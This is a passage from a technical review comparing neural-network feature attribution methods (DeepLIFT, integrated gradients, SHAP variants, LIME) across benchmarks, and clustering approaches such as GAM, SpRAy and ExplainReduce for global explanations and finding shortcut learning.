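It then keeps only the main directions of this matrix and multiplies the example's gradient by the result. Finally, it multiplies each entry of that product by the corresponding feature's difference from its training mean. This gives more weight to directions in which the model's output often changes.

| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
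|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Equal scores for every feature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

As in the height experiment, the methods that multiply by the input and use a single baseline gave similar results, at least on the two harder tasks. DeepSHAP, which used 200 baselines, assigned less attribution to the noise features. But Katakam did not test plain saliency, and defined the right answer as the realised contribution, which is a feature's effect times its difference from the mean. The results therefore neither support nor contradict saliency's lead in the height experiment.

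Some of the attribution to noise may also be correct. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data, even though the labels contained random errors, but only about 85 percent on new data for the two harder tasks. To fit the wrong labels, the networks had to memorise them, and they may have used the noise features to do so. Katakam derived the right answers from the formula that generated the labels, so attributing a prediction to noise would count as an error even if the network had used the noise.

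The noise matters less for a global ranking than these figures suggest. On the interaction task, integrated gradients gave 53 percent of a typical local attribution to 14 noise features and 47 percent to six useful ones, an average of about 4 percent per noise feature and 8 percent per useful one. If the shares were fairly even within each group, averaging over examples would still rank all six useful features above the noise.

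In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues planted 20, 100 or 500 causal features among 26,000 genes or 350,000 genetic variants, with sample sizes of only 1,000 or 5,000. They compared DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP with other ways of selecting features, but not with saliency. LIME and the methods that remove features one at a time or in groups took too much computation to run on the variants. At that scale, the practical choice may be among gradient-based methods, so it is more important to find out whether DeepLIFT's weakness on rare features comes from its last multiplication.

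## Comparisons on real data without a known answer

When researchers have no known answer to check against, they usually either test whether different attribution methods agree or remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

### Agreement between methods

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared several methods on five text datasets. They trained a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They then computed attributions for 500 test examples from each dataset and measured agreement on each example with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages about 0 for unrelated ones.

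| Dataset | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, BiLSTM | DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, DistilBERT | Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| IMDb (sentiment) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
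| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

On SST-2, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rank words similarly enough on the BiLSTM to seem interchangeable, but almost independently on DistilBERT. Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients would give equal values if computed exactly with the same single baseline. If they shared one here, numerical error explains most of the disagreement behind their τ of about 0.5 on DistilBERT.

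A low τ doesn't show that either method is wrong. Neely and colleagues point out that if two words together create a contradiction, there may be no right answer about which matters more. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. Suppose two methods rank the same two words of a 20-word sentence first and second, and give the other 18 tiny scores in random order. Of the 190 word pairs, only the 37 that include a top-two word are sure to be in the same order, so τ averages about 0.19.

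A high τ isn't proof of quality either, because methods can share a flaw. In Reynolds and Pan's experiment with planted variants, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP agreed almost perfectly, and all missed about 60 percent of the dominant variants. Agreement does show whether one method can stand in for another, which is useful when one of them needs much less computation.

### The same sensors at different times

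Two methods can also agree on a global ranking but differ in the details behind it. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied a network that detects arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings from dozens of sensor channels. They used DeepLIFT to explain the network's predictions to eight professional sleep scorers, and compared DeepLIFT with Gradient SHAP in an appendix.

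For each method, Kraft and colleagues added up every channel's positive attributions over time and ranked the channels by the total. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. When they compared the attributions over time within each channel, the correlations were weak for most channels and moderate for only one, a belt that measures breathing at the abdomen.

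This can happen because summing over time discards the timing. If DeepLIFT scores a channel (3, 0, 0) at three moments and Gradient SHAP scores it (0, 0, 3), both totals are 3, even though the two methods place the channel's importance at different moments.

However, the correlation of 0.93 comes from a single arousal in a single patient, so it is "global" only in that it combines many moments. Kraft and colleagues also charted many arousals together, but only with DeepLIFT, so we can't use that chart to check whether the methods agree over many examples. One counterexample is enough to show that methods can agree on totals while disagreeing on details, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens.

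The chart shows how much one example can differ from the overall ranking. Its top three channels were abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing, while both methods ranked muscle activity, abdominal breathing and left-eye movement highest for the single arousal. Pulse, second in the chart, was the channel on which the two methods agreed least over time. For helpfulness, the sleep scorers rated the explanations of single arousals 8.4 out of 10 and the chart 7.1.

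The methods may also have agreed partly because they shared a baseline of random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of this noise falls outside the range of 0 to 1 to which the preprocessing scaled the derived channels. Both methods multiply by the difference from the baseline, so an unrealistic baseline could push the same channels up both rankings. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that the noise may create artefacts, but they wanted to see whether the scorers would notice unfaithful explanations, not to discover new signs of arousal.

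### Removing the highest-ranked features

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model itself instead of with another explanation. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its prediction and $R$ the set of features ranked highest. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when those features are missing, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R)$$

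A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. These goals can conflict, as in the model $\min(1, a + b) + 0.5c$, where all three inputs equal 1 and removing an input sets it to 0. With no inputs removed, the output is 1.5.

| Highest-ranked feature | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
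| $c$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The explanation that puts $c$ first scores better on comprehensiveness, because $b$ can replace $a$ when $a$ is removed, but the one that puts $a$ first scores better on sufficiency, because $a$ alone produces more of the output than $c$ does.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how the output will change when the input changes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure is not neutral and should depend on what the explanation claims. For example, a lender that tells a rejected applicant "these reasons changed the outcome" makes a different claim from one that says "these reasons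 alone were enough".

The measures also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for models that read documents, found that several faithfulness measures, including sufficiency, ranked the attribution methods in similar orders, but that two others did not correlate with any of the rest.

Removing features also creates unusual inputs. A sentence missing a fifth of its words may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Removing the same number of random features as a comparison only partly controls for this, because some removals produce more unusual inputs than others. Researchers can instead retrain the network without the features, so the altered inputs are no longer unusual. But the result then describes a new network, which may have learned to rely on other features in place of the removed ones.

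### Words that express agency

In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) ran removal tests on BERTAgent. This transformer scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. The tests used 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from accounts of verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets. For each text, the researchers removed or kept various fractions of the words with the largest absolute attributions.

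DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. Integrated gradients did better but took about ten times as long. It needed 0.454 seconds per text, compared with 0.046 for DeepLIFT and 0.047 for Gradient SHAP. At those speeds, explaining a million texts would take about 126 hours with integrated gradients and 13 with DeepLIFT.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because Aghababaei and colleagues chose the baseline and number of steps for integrated gradients using the same datasets and measures, but ran DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP with their reference implementations. The tuning probably mattered little, since the four baselines they tried gave similar results and using more than 50 steps hardly changed the two scores. A more serious concern is that Gradient SHAP took almost exactly as long as DeepLIFT, which needs only one backward pass. This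 suggests Gradient SHAP used very few random draws, so its poor scores may come mostly from sampling error that more draws would reduce.

Sampling error also matters less for a global explanation than these results suggest. Aghababaei and colleagues removed a different set of words from each text and averaged the test scores, which measures how good the local explanations are on average. A test of a global explanation would remove the same list of words from every text, as Mor and colleagues did. To illustrate the difference with the lender's model, this table gives the average change in an applicant's score when one feature is removed by setting it to zero.

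| Method | Removing each applicant's own top feature | Removing the top feature of the global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient times input | 5.5 | 4 |
| Saliency | 3 | 3 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns here, but they don't have to. A method with noisy scores can choose the wrong words in many individual texts and still produce a good global list, because averaging signed scores cancels random errors. A method with a small error in the same direction on every text might choose the right words in most texts but produce a worse global list. Gradient SHAP with few draws could therefore be a reasonable way to find the words that matter across a million texts, even if it explains individual texts poorly.

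### Hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The networks predicted death, length of stay, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, the researchers trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, giving nine combinations of network and task. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), with random attributions as a control.

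The table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher score. The last column is each method's total across its comparisons with all the other methods and the random control.

| Method | Beat random attributions | Beat integrated gradients | All comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 of 36 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 43 of 51 |
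| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 31 of 51 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 21 of 51 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 20 of 51 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 17 of 51 |

Gradient-weighted attention combines a network's attention weights with their gradients, so it works only on the six combinations with attention. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by changing the input many times. GIM is a modified gradient method designed for language models.

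DeepLIFT came fifth of the six methods by share of comparisons won. It lost to random attributions three times, all on networks with attention, which was half of the combinations that used such networks. Fan and colleagues suggest that self-repair is the cause, in which later parts of a network compensate for a change in an earlier part. For example, attention weights add up to 1, so when one hospital event loses weight, others gain it.

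Self-repair can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues say it also affects integrated gradients, which beat the random control every time. The software may also be partly responsible. The researchers released their code through PyHealth, whose DeepLIFT covers only simple activation functions, so a complete implementation might perform differently.

The counts also don't include the margins, so a narrow win is weighted the same as a large one. The nine combinations aren't independent because they share three datasets. The transformer predicted length of stay with only 24 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for StageNet, and even a faithful explanation of such a poor model is of little use.

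The running times help someone choose a method for a whole population. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36 percent faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

### Similar explanations for similar inputs

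DeepLIFT does much better on robustness, which measures whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, tested DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP on eight tabular datasets, with three networks for each. They created 100 slightly altered copies of each test example by moving its values towards those of a similar real example, and discarded copies that changed the predicted class. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of remaining copies and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, the robustness of an explanation is

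$$R(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{N}} \rho\big(\phi(x), \phi(\tilde{x})\big)$$

On "adult", one of the eight datasets, integrated gradients was less robust on average than DeepLIFT and LRP. Vascotto and colleagues say that the order depends on the dataset and give no overall ranking. They also combined the three methods into one explanation and called it robust if its own score and the score predicted from nearby examples were both at least 0.8. The share of examples with robust explanations ranged from 0 to 79 percent across the datasets, so the data can matter at least as much as the method.

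A follow-up, *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for each method, but on only one dataset. The researchers trained a network to predict frost in Poland from eight weather variables. On the roughly 300 frost events in the test set, average robustness was 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.77 for LRP. LRP sometimes returned zero for every feature. The researchers chose its epsilon rule because it caused this problem least often on the frost data, while the earlier analysis had used the gamma rule for the same reason. LRP's rank therefore depends partly on which rule the analyst picks.

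For each frost event, Vascotto and colleagues also averaged the explanations of its altered copies, giving closer copies more weight. With DeepLIFT, the ranking from this average had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for the original event. An average over nearly identical examples can therefore describe a single one of them very well.

Robustness doesn't show that an explanation is right. A method that gave every input the same scores would be perfectly robust but explain nothing. A low robustness score can also come from the network itself. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures largely ignore differences in the model's output, and can expose weaknesses in the network instead of in the attribution method. In the lender's model, the gradient for savings drops from 3 to 0 when savings pass 20,000 dollars. Two applicants on either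 side of that line should get different gradients, because an extra dollar of savings affects the model's output differently for each.

### Why DeepLIFT's rank changes

| Study | Type of network | Measure | DeepLIFT's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Transformer | Removal | In the bottom two of four |
| Fan and colleagues | Recurrent, with and without attention, and transformer | Removal | Fifth of six |
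| Vascotto and colleagues, 2024 | Fully connected | Robustness | Above integrated gradients on "adult", varies elsewhere |
| Vascotto and colleagues, 2025 | Fully connected | Robustness | First of three |

DeepLIFT ranks low in the removal tests and higher in the robustness tests, but the two kinds of test were run on different types of network. These studies therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the test and how much from the network.

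The best evidence that architecture matters is Neely and colleagues' agreement figures, because they changed the network while keeping the data and methods the same. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed much less on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM. DeepLIFT's original rules don't cover attention, so its quality probably depends on the network. Agreement alone can't show which method got worse, but the removal tests suggest it was mainly DeepLIFT.

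The baseline can change the ranking too, especially if the removal test and the attribution method use different values to represent a missing feature. Gradient SHAP, with the four applicants as baselines, gives applicant A's clean payment record the largest of A's three attributions. A removal test that sets missed payments to zero would not change the model's output for A, who has none, so it would count this attribution as a failure even though it is correct relative to those baselines. Integrated gradients with the all-zero baseline would pass the same test because it also uses zero to represent a missing feature.

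An analyst working with a transformer has good reason to prefer integrated gradients to DeepLIFT, or at least to compare the two on a few hundred examples first. For a small fully connected network, these studies give no strong reason to use integrated gradients, which is slower.

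## Grouping similar attributions to find different decision rules

Averaging attributions over all examples gives a poor global explanation if the model uses different rules for different examples, even if the attribution method is very faithful. Suppose a model judges half of its examples almost entirely by feature A and the other half almost entirely by feature B. The mean absolute normalised attribution is then about 0.5 for both features, although the model doesn't weigh them equally on any example.

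Per-class averages separate the decision rules only if the model uses different rules for different classes. If each rule produces both classes, every class average still mixes the two rules. The analyst can instead group examples with similar attributions and describe each group separately. The analyst doesn't need to know the groups in advance but does have to define "similar", and different definitions can produce different groups.

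### How Global Attribution Mapping forms groups

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, proposed Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) for data in which every feature has a clear meaning, such as a table. It works with local attributions from any method. GAM begins by normalising each list and dropping the signs, so that every example's scores add up to 1. The integrated gradients for the lender's four applicants then become:

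| Applicant | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | income, savings, missed payments |
| B | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | savings, missed payments, income |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | savings, income, missed payments |
| D | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.53 | missed payments, income, savings |

Next, GAM measures the distance between every two lists, $a$ and $b$. The weighted Kendall distance looks for pairs of features that the lists put in opposite orders. Each feature has the weight $w_i = a_i b_i$, and each such pair adds the product of its two weights:

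$$d_K(a, b) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, \mathbb{1}\big[\,a \text{ and } b \text{ order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}\,\big]$$

The attributions for applicants A and C differ only in how they rank income and savings. The weights are 0.67 × 0.40 = 0.27 for income and 0.33 × 0.60 = 0.20 for savings. Multiplying the unrounded weights gives a distance of about 0.053.

The alternative is the weighted Spearman distance, which uses each feature's ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$ in the two lists:

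$$d_S(a, b) = \sum_i a_i b_i (r_i - s_i)^2$$

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend it for larger datasets because it takes less time when there are many features.

GAM then groups the lists with K-medoids clustering. The algorithm picks $K$ lists at random as centres, called medoids, and assigns every other list to the nearest one. In each group, the list with the smallest total distance to the other members becomes the new medoid. The algorithm repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Each medoid is the attribution of a real example, whereas an average may not match any example. The global explanation consists of the $K$ medoids and the size and members of each group.

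The analyst has to choose $K$, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the silhouette score. If $u$ is an example's average distance to its own group and $v$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{v - u}{\max(u, v)}$$

A value near 1 means the example fits its group well. The analyst tries several values of $K$ and keeps the one with the highest average. GAM compares every pair of examples, so using 1,000 examples requires computing about 500,000 distances, and using 10,000 requires about 50 million.

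### What the distances ignore

Dropping the signs discards the direction of influence. For the models $F = x_1x_2$ and $G = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, every list becomes (0.5, 0.5), so GAM would find only one group for each model. Signed attributions give two groups for $F$ and four for $G$.

The weights cause a less obvious problem because they multiply the two lists' scores, so a feature with a score of zero in either list drops out of the distance. The rankings for applicants A and D differ only in the position of missed payments, and A's score for missed payments is zero, so the Kendall distance between them is zero. The distance between B and C is zero for the same reason. If the analyst asks for two groups, GAM therefore puts A with D and B with C, whether it uses the Kendall or the Spearman distance. Yet missed payments make up more than half of D's attribution and none of A's. If A becomes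 the medoid, the explanation for D's group gives missed payments no importance. Grouping by the sum of the differences between normalised scores would instead put A with C and B with D.

The products can also make opposite rules look close. The lists (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) have a Kendall distance of about 0.003. The lists (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), which barely differ, have a distance of about 0.06, roughly 20 times as large.

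GAM's Kendall distance is not a proper metric, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as one. In a proper metric, a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. GAM's distance would meet this condition if its weights were positive and the same for every pair of lists, but they change from pair to pair. For example, the distance from A to C is 0.053, while the route through D totals only 0.013. An analyst who uses GAM should probably also try an ordinary distance and check whether the groups change.

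### How GAM did in tests

Ibrahim and colleagues generated data with two features and two classes. For some examples only feature A determined the class, and for the rest only feature B did. They trained a small network, which reached 99 percent accuracy, and applied GAM to 2,000 test examples.

| Local attributions | Share of examples that depend on A | Group with A on top | Group with B on top |
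|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 50% | 953 | 1,047 |
| LIME | 75% | 1,436 | 564 |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 610 | 1,390 |

The groups from LIME were close to the right sizes. With integrated gradients, at least about 390 of the roughly 1,000 examples that depend on A ended up in the wrong group. With DeepLIFT, both the importances and the groups varied greatly with the baseline.

Much of this difficulty comes from the data. Examples that depend on A are centred on (1, 1), and those that depend on B are centred on (4, 4). A baseline in the middle of one cluster is far from the other cluster in both features, so attributions for examples in that other cluster partly reflect the distance between the two. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for a baseline at which the network's prediction was neutral, but a neutral prediction doesn't remove this effect. Using a separate baseline for each cluster might,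 but that requires already knowing the groups that GAM is meant to find.

The LIME result provides little evidence about the clustering. With only two features, any two lists that rank them in the same order have a distance of zero, so splitting the examples into two groups just sorts them by which feature has the higher score. The test mostly shows that LIME usually ranked the right feature first.

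A second test used a standard dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms with 23 features. Ibrahim and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 mushrooms with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME, then sorted each method's attributions into three groups. All three methods ranked odour and spore-print colour near the top. On average, about 7 of the top 10 features matched the top 10 of a separate model made of decision trees. Two random lists of 10 from 23 features would share about 4, so the agreement is better than chance but moderate. We also can't learn much from this test about whether the groups are useful, because they were so similar. With DeepLIFT, an average of 8 of the top 10 features were the same in all three groups.

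The groups were more distinct on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements from three species. With LIME attributions, the silhouette score was 0.95 for three groups, compared with 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. But the groups matched the predicted species with one exception, so averaging attributions by predicted species would have given nearly the same groups without clustering.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran two user studies with data on credit applications. In one, they trained a network on seven useful features and three noise features, hid the feature names, and showed 55 online workers GAM's importances as a bar chart. When asked to remove the three least important features, the workers picked the noise features in 94 percent of cases. A single overall ranking could have worked just as well for this task. In the other study, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with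 SP-LIME, which shows a few well-chosen examples. The practitioners split almost evenly between preferring GAM, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference.

### Clustering heatmaps of photographs

Clustering is more useful for photographs, where nobody can list the features in advance. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy clusters heatmaps, which are local attributions drawn as images. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with LRP. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and researchers now use his name for models that rely on shortcuts (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

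The best-known example comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source, and the classifier relied on that tag to recognise horses. Averaging the heatmaps for all the horse pictures would make the tag's score about five times smaller, whereas clustering the heatmaps can put the tagged pictures in their own group.

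SpRAy treats each heatmap as a point in a network of similarities. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one way to do this. Two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ get the similarity

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

or zero if they are not near neighbours. The parameter $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program puts the similarities in a matrix $S$ and each heatmap's total similarity in a diagonal matrix $D$. It then computes

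$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

and finds the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can group.

The eigenvalues also suggest how many groups there are. Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8, and the large jump after the second one suggests two groups. The eigenvector for 0.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the pairs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also draws the coordinates as a two-dimensional map, so people can look for groups by eye.

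Lapuschkin and colleagues found a second problem this way. A deep network was relying on image padding, the filler around a picture, which was a by-product of the final stage of training. They report that they missed this when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes, and noticed it only by using SpRAy.

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel may be better at finding shortcuts with a fixed position, such as a tag in the corner, than at separating legitimate ways of recognising a horse. If two heatmaps each have all their relevance on a single pixel, they match only if it is the same pixel, and a tag is often in the same corner while a horse's ear can be anywhere. Shrinking the heatmaps first, or using attributions from deeper layers, reduces this dependence on position.

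### Why a cluster needs a test

Similar heatmaps in a cluster suggest but don't prove that the classifier uses whatever they highlight. The pictures in a cluster usually share other things too. For example, tagged horse pictures may come from one photographer who always worked at the same riding events. The attribution method may also produce similar patterns for reasons unrelated to the classifier's decision.

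The analyst can test the suspicion by changing the suspected cue and running the model again. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* calls this counterfactual testing, in which one or a few factors change and everything else stays constant. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Together, these edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps. It would also be sensible to paste an unrelated mark of the same size into the same corner, to check whether any unusual object there changes the answer.

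An intervention still can't show whether a cue is legitimate, because that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the classifier should judge the bird itself, but relevant evidence if it should classify the bird by habitat.

### How well SpRAy finds known shortcuts

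In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on shortcuts they already knew about. They used nine versions of five image datasets, and built eight of the versions to contain a strong shortcut. In one version of a dataset of faces, for example, 490 of 500 smiling people had a bold watermark and 490 of 500 people who weren't smiling had a faint one, leaving 20 exceptions. A network trained on such data can score well by using the watermark but fail on the exceptions.

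A network with this failure can still have high ordinary accuracy. In "Squares", an artificial dataset, the network should judge the brightness of a small square but can use the background instead. One network scored 97.5 percent on validation images with the same shortcut, but its average accuracy over the four combinations of square and background was only 51.1 percent, about the same as guessing.

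Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label each image by whether it had the shortcut cue. The table shows the results for the rare combinations, which matter most for correcting the network.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Images that SpRAy placed in rare groups | Share placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, one rare group | Background brightness | 9 | 100% |
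| Smiling faces, two rare groups | Boldness of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Tissue samples, one rare group | Hospital's colour tint | 11 | 82% |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

For another version of the tissue data, they got usable labels for only one of the two classes. They got none for the remaining three dataset versions, which included both versions of a task in which gender was the shortcut for predicting blond hair.

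The labels for smiling faces were right for about 96 percent of the images. Assuming that every smiling person had a bold watermark and everyone else a faint one would have been right for 98 percent, but it would have missed all 20 exceptions. SpRAy found 13 of them, along with 29 false alarms.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have revealed cues that the networks really used. In the tissue data, it grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the hair data, it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check whether the networks used these cues, and did not pursue the question.

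Much of the work was also manual. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. One of the mapping methods often split a large group into several pieces, which could make a single rule look like several. The choice of layer had the largest effect, and they had to find a good one by trial and error. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not always cluster well, and messier ones sometimes did. Delzer and Bender also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and an auditor who doesn't know could easily stop at the wrong map.

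The task was unusually hard because most of the rare groups had only ten images. The results therefore apply more to rare exceptions than to common shortcuts such as the horse tag.

### Correcting the network

Delzer and Bender also tested five methods for correcting the networks. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, for two of these methods. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut, and trains the network to be less sensitive to that direction. CFKD makes small changes to an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

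| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue samples, one rare group | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

Methods that use explanations did best on eight of the nine dataset versions, and CFKD did best on six. CFKD doesn't need labels for the shortcut, so SpRAy's errors don't affect it. But unlike the other methods, CFKD also had a stand-in for a human expert, a teacher network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the shortcut. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

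SpRAy's errors seem to have made RR-ClArC perform worse on the smiling faces and follicles, but not all of the variation comes from the labels. On the first version of Squares, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. In every dataset except the follicles, each rare group had only two validation images, so choosing the best settings was partly luck.

### Choosing local models that make predictions

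GAM and SpRAy assign every example to a group, but they don't measure how well the group's explanation accounts for the model's output on that example. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) proposes a method that does. Its local explanations are simple models that can predict the output for any input, and it selects a few of them, called proxies, to represent the whole model.

A gradient can supply such a model. Together with the output at example $x^{(n)}$, it defines the linear function

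$$g_n(x) = F\big(x^{(n)}\big) + \nabla F\big(x^{(n)}\big) \cdot \big(x - x^{(n)}\big)$$

For the lender, applicant A's gradient gives $2x_1 + 3x_2 - 4x_3$ and applicant B's gives $2x_1 + 6 - 4x_3$. The table shows each formula's squared error in predicting the four applicants' scores.

| Local model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 36 | 81 | 0 |
| From B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

These two proxies reproduce all four scores exactly if each applicant is assigned the one that fits better. A and D, whose savings are below the cap, form one group, and B and C, whose savings are above it, form the other. GAM produced the same groups but did not make the reason for them clear.

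In general, ExplainReduce looks for a set $S$ of $k$ local models with a small average loss, where each example uses whichever proxy fits it best:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{i \in S}\, \ell\big(g_i(x^{(n)}), F(x^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The method can also maximise coverage, the share of examples that at least one proxy predicts to within a chosen tolerance, or balance both aims. Like SP-LIME, it selects one item at a time, adding the proxy that helps most at each step. This achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage or reduction in loss, and Seppäläinen and colleagues found that it came much closer to the best in practice.

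The ExplainReduce paper tests its method on 12 datasets, with local explanations from gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and other methods. In the cases it highlights, five selected explanations, called proxies, predicted the model's outputs on new data about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little further improvement. A few proxies can beat the full set because an explanation fitted to one example may predict its neighbours badly, while the selection favours explanations that work for many examples.

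The result doesn't mean that every model has five rules. On Adult, a dataset of census records, a single linear model predicted new outputs better than the full set of local explanations did, although it came within the tolerance for only about 60 percent of examples. Comparing the proxies with one simple model is therefore worthwhile before interpreting them as separate rules. Artificial data with four clusters, each with its own linear formula, provides better evidence that the method can find real rules. ExplainReduce assigned most examples to the right cluster, and its proxies were close to the original formulas.

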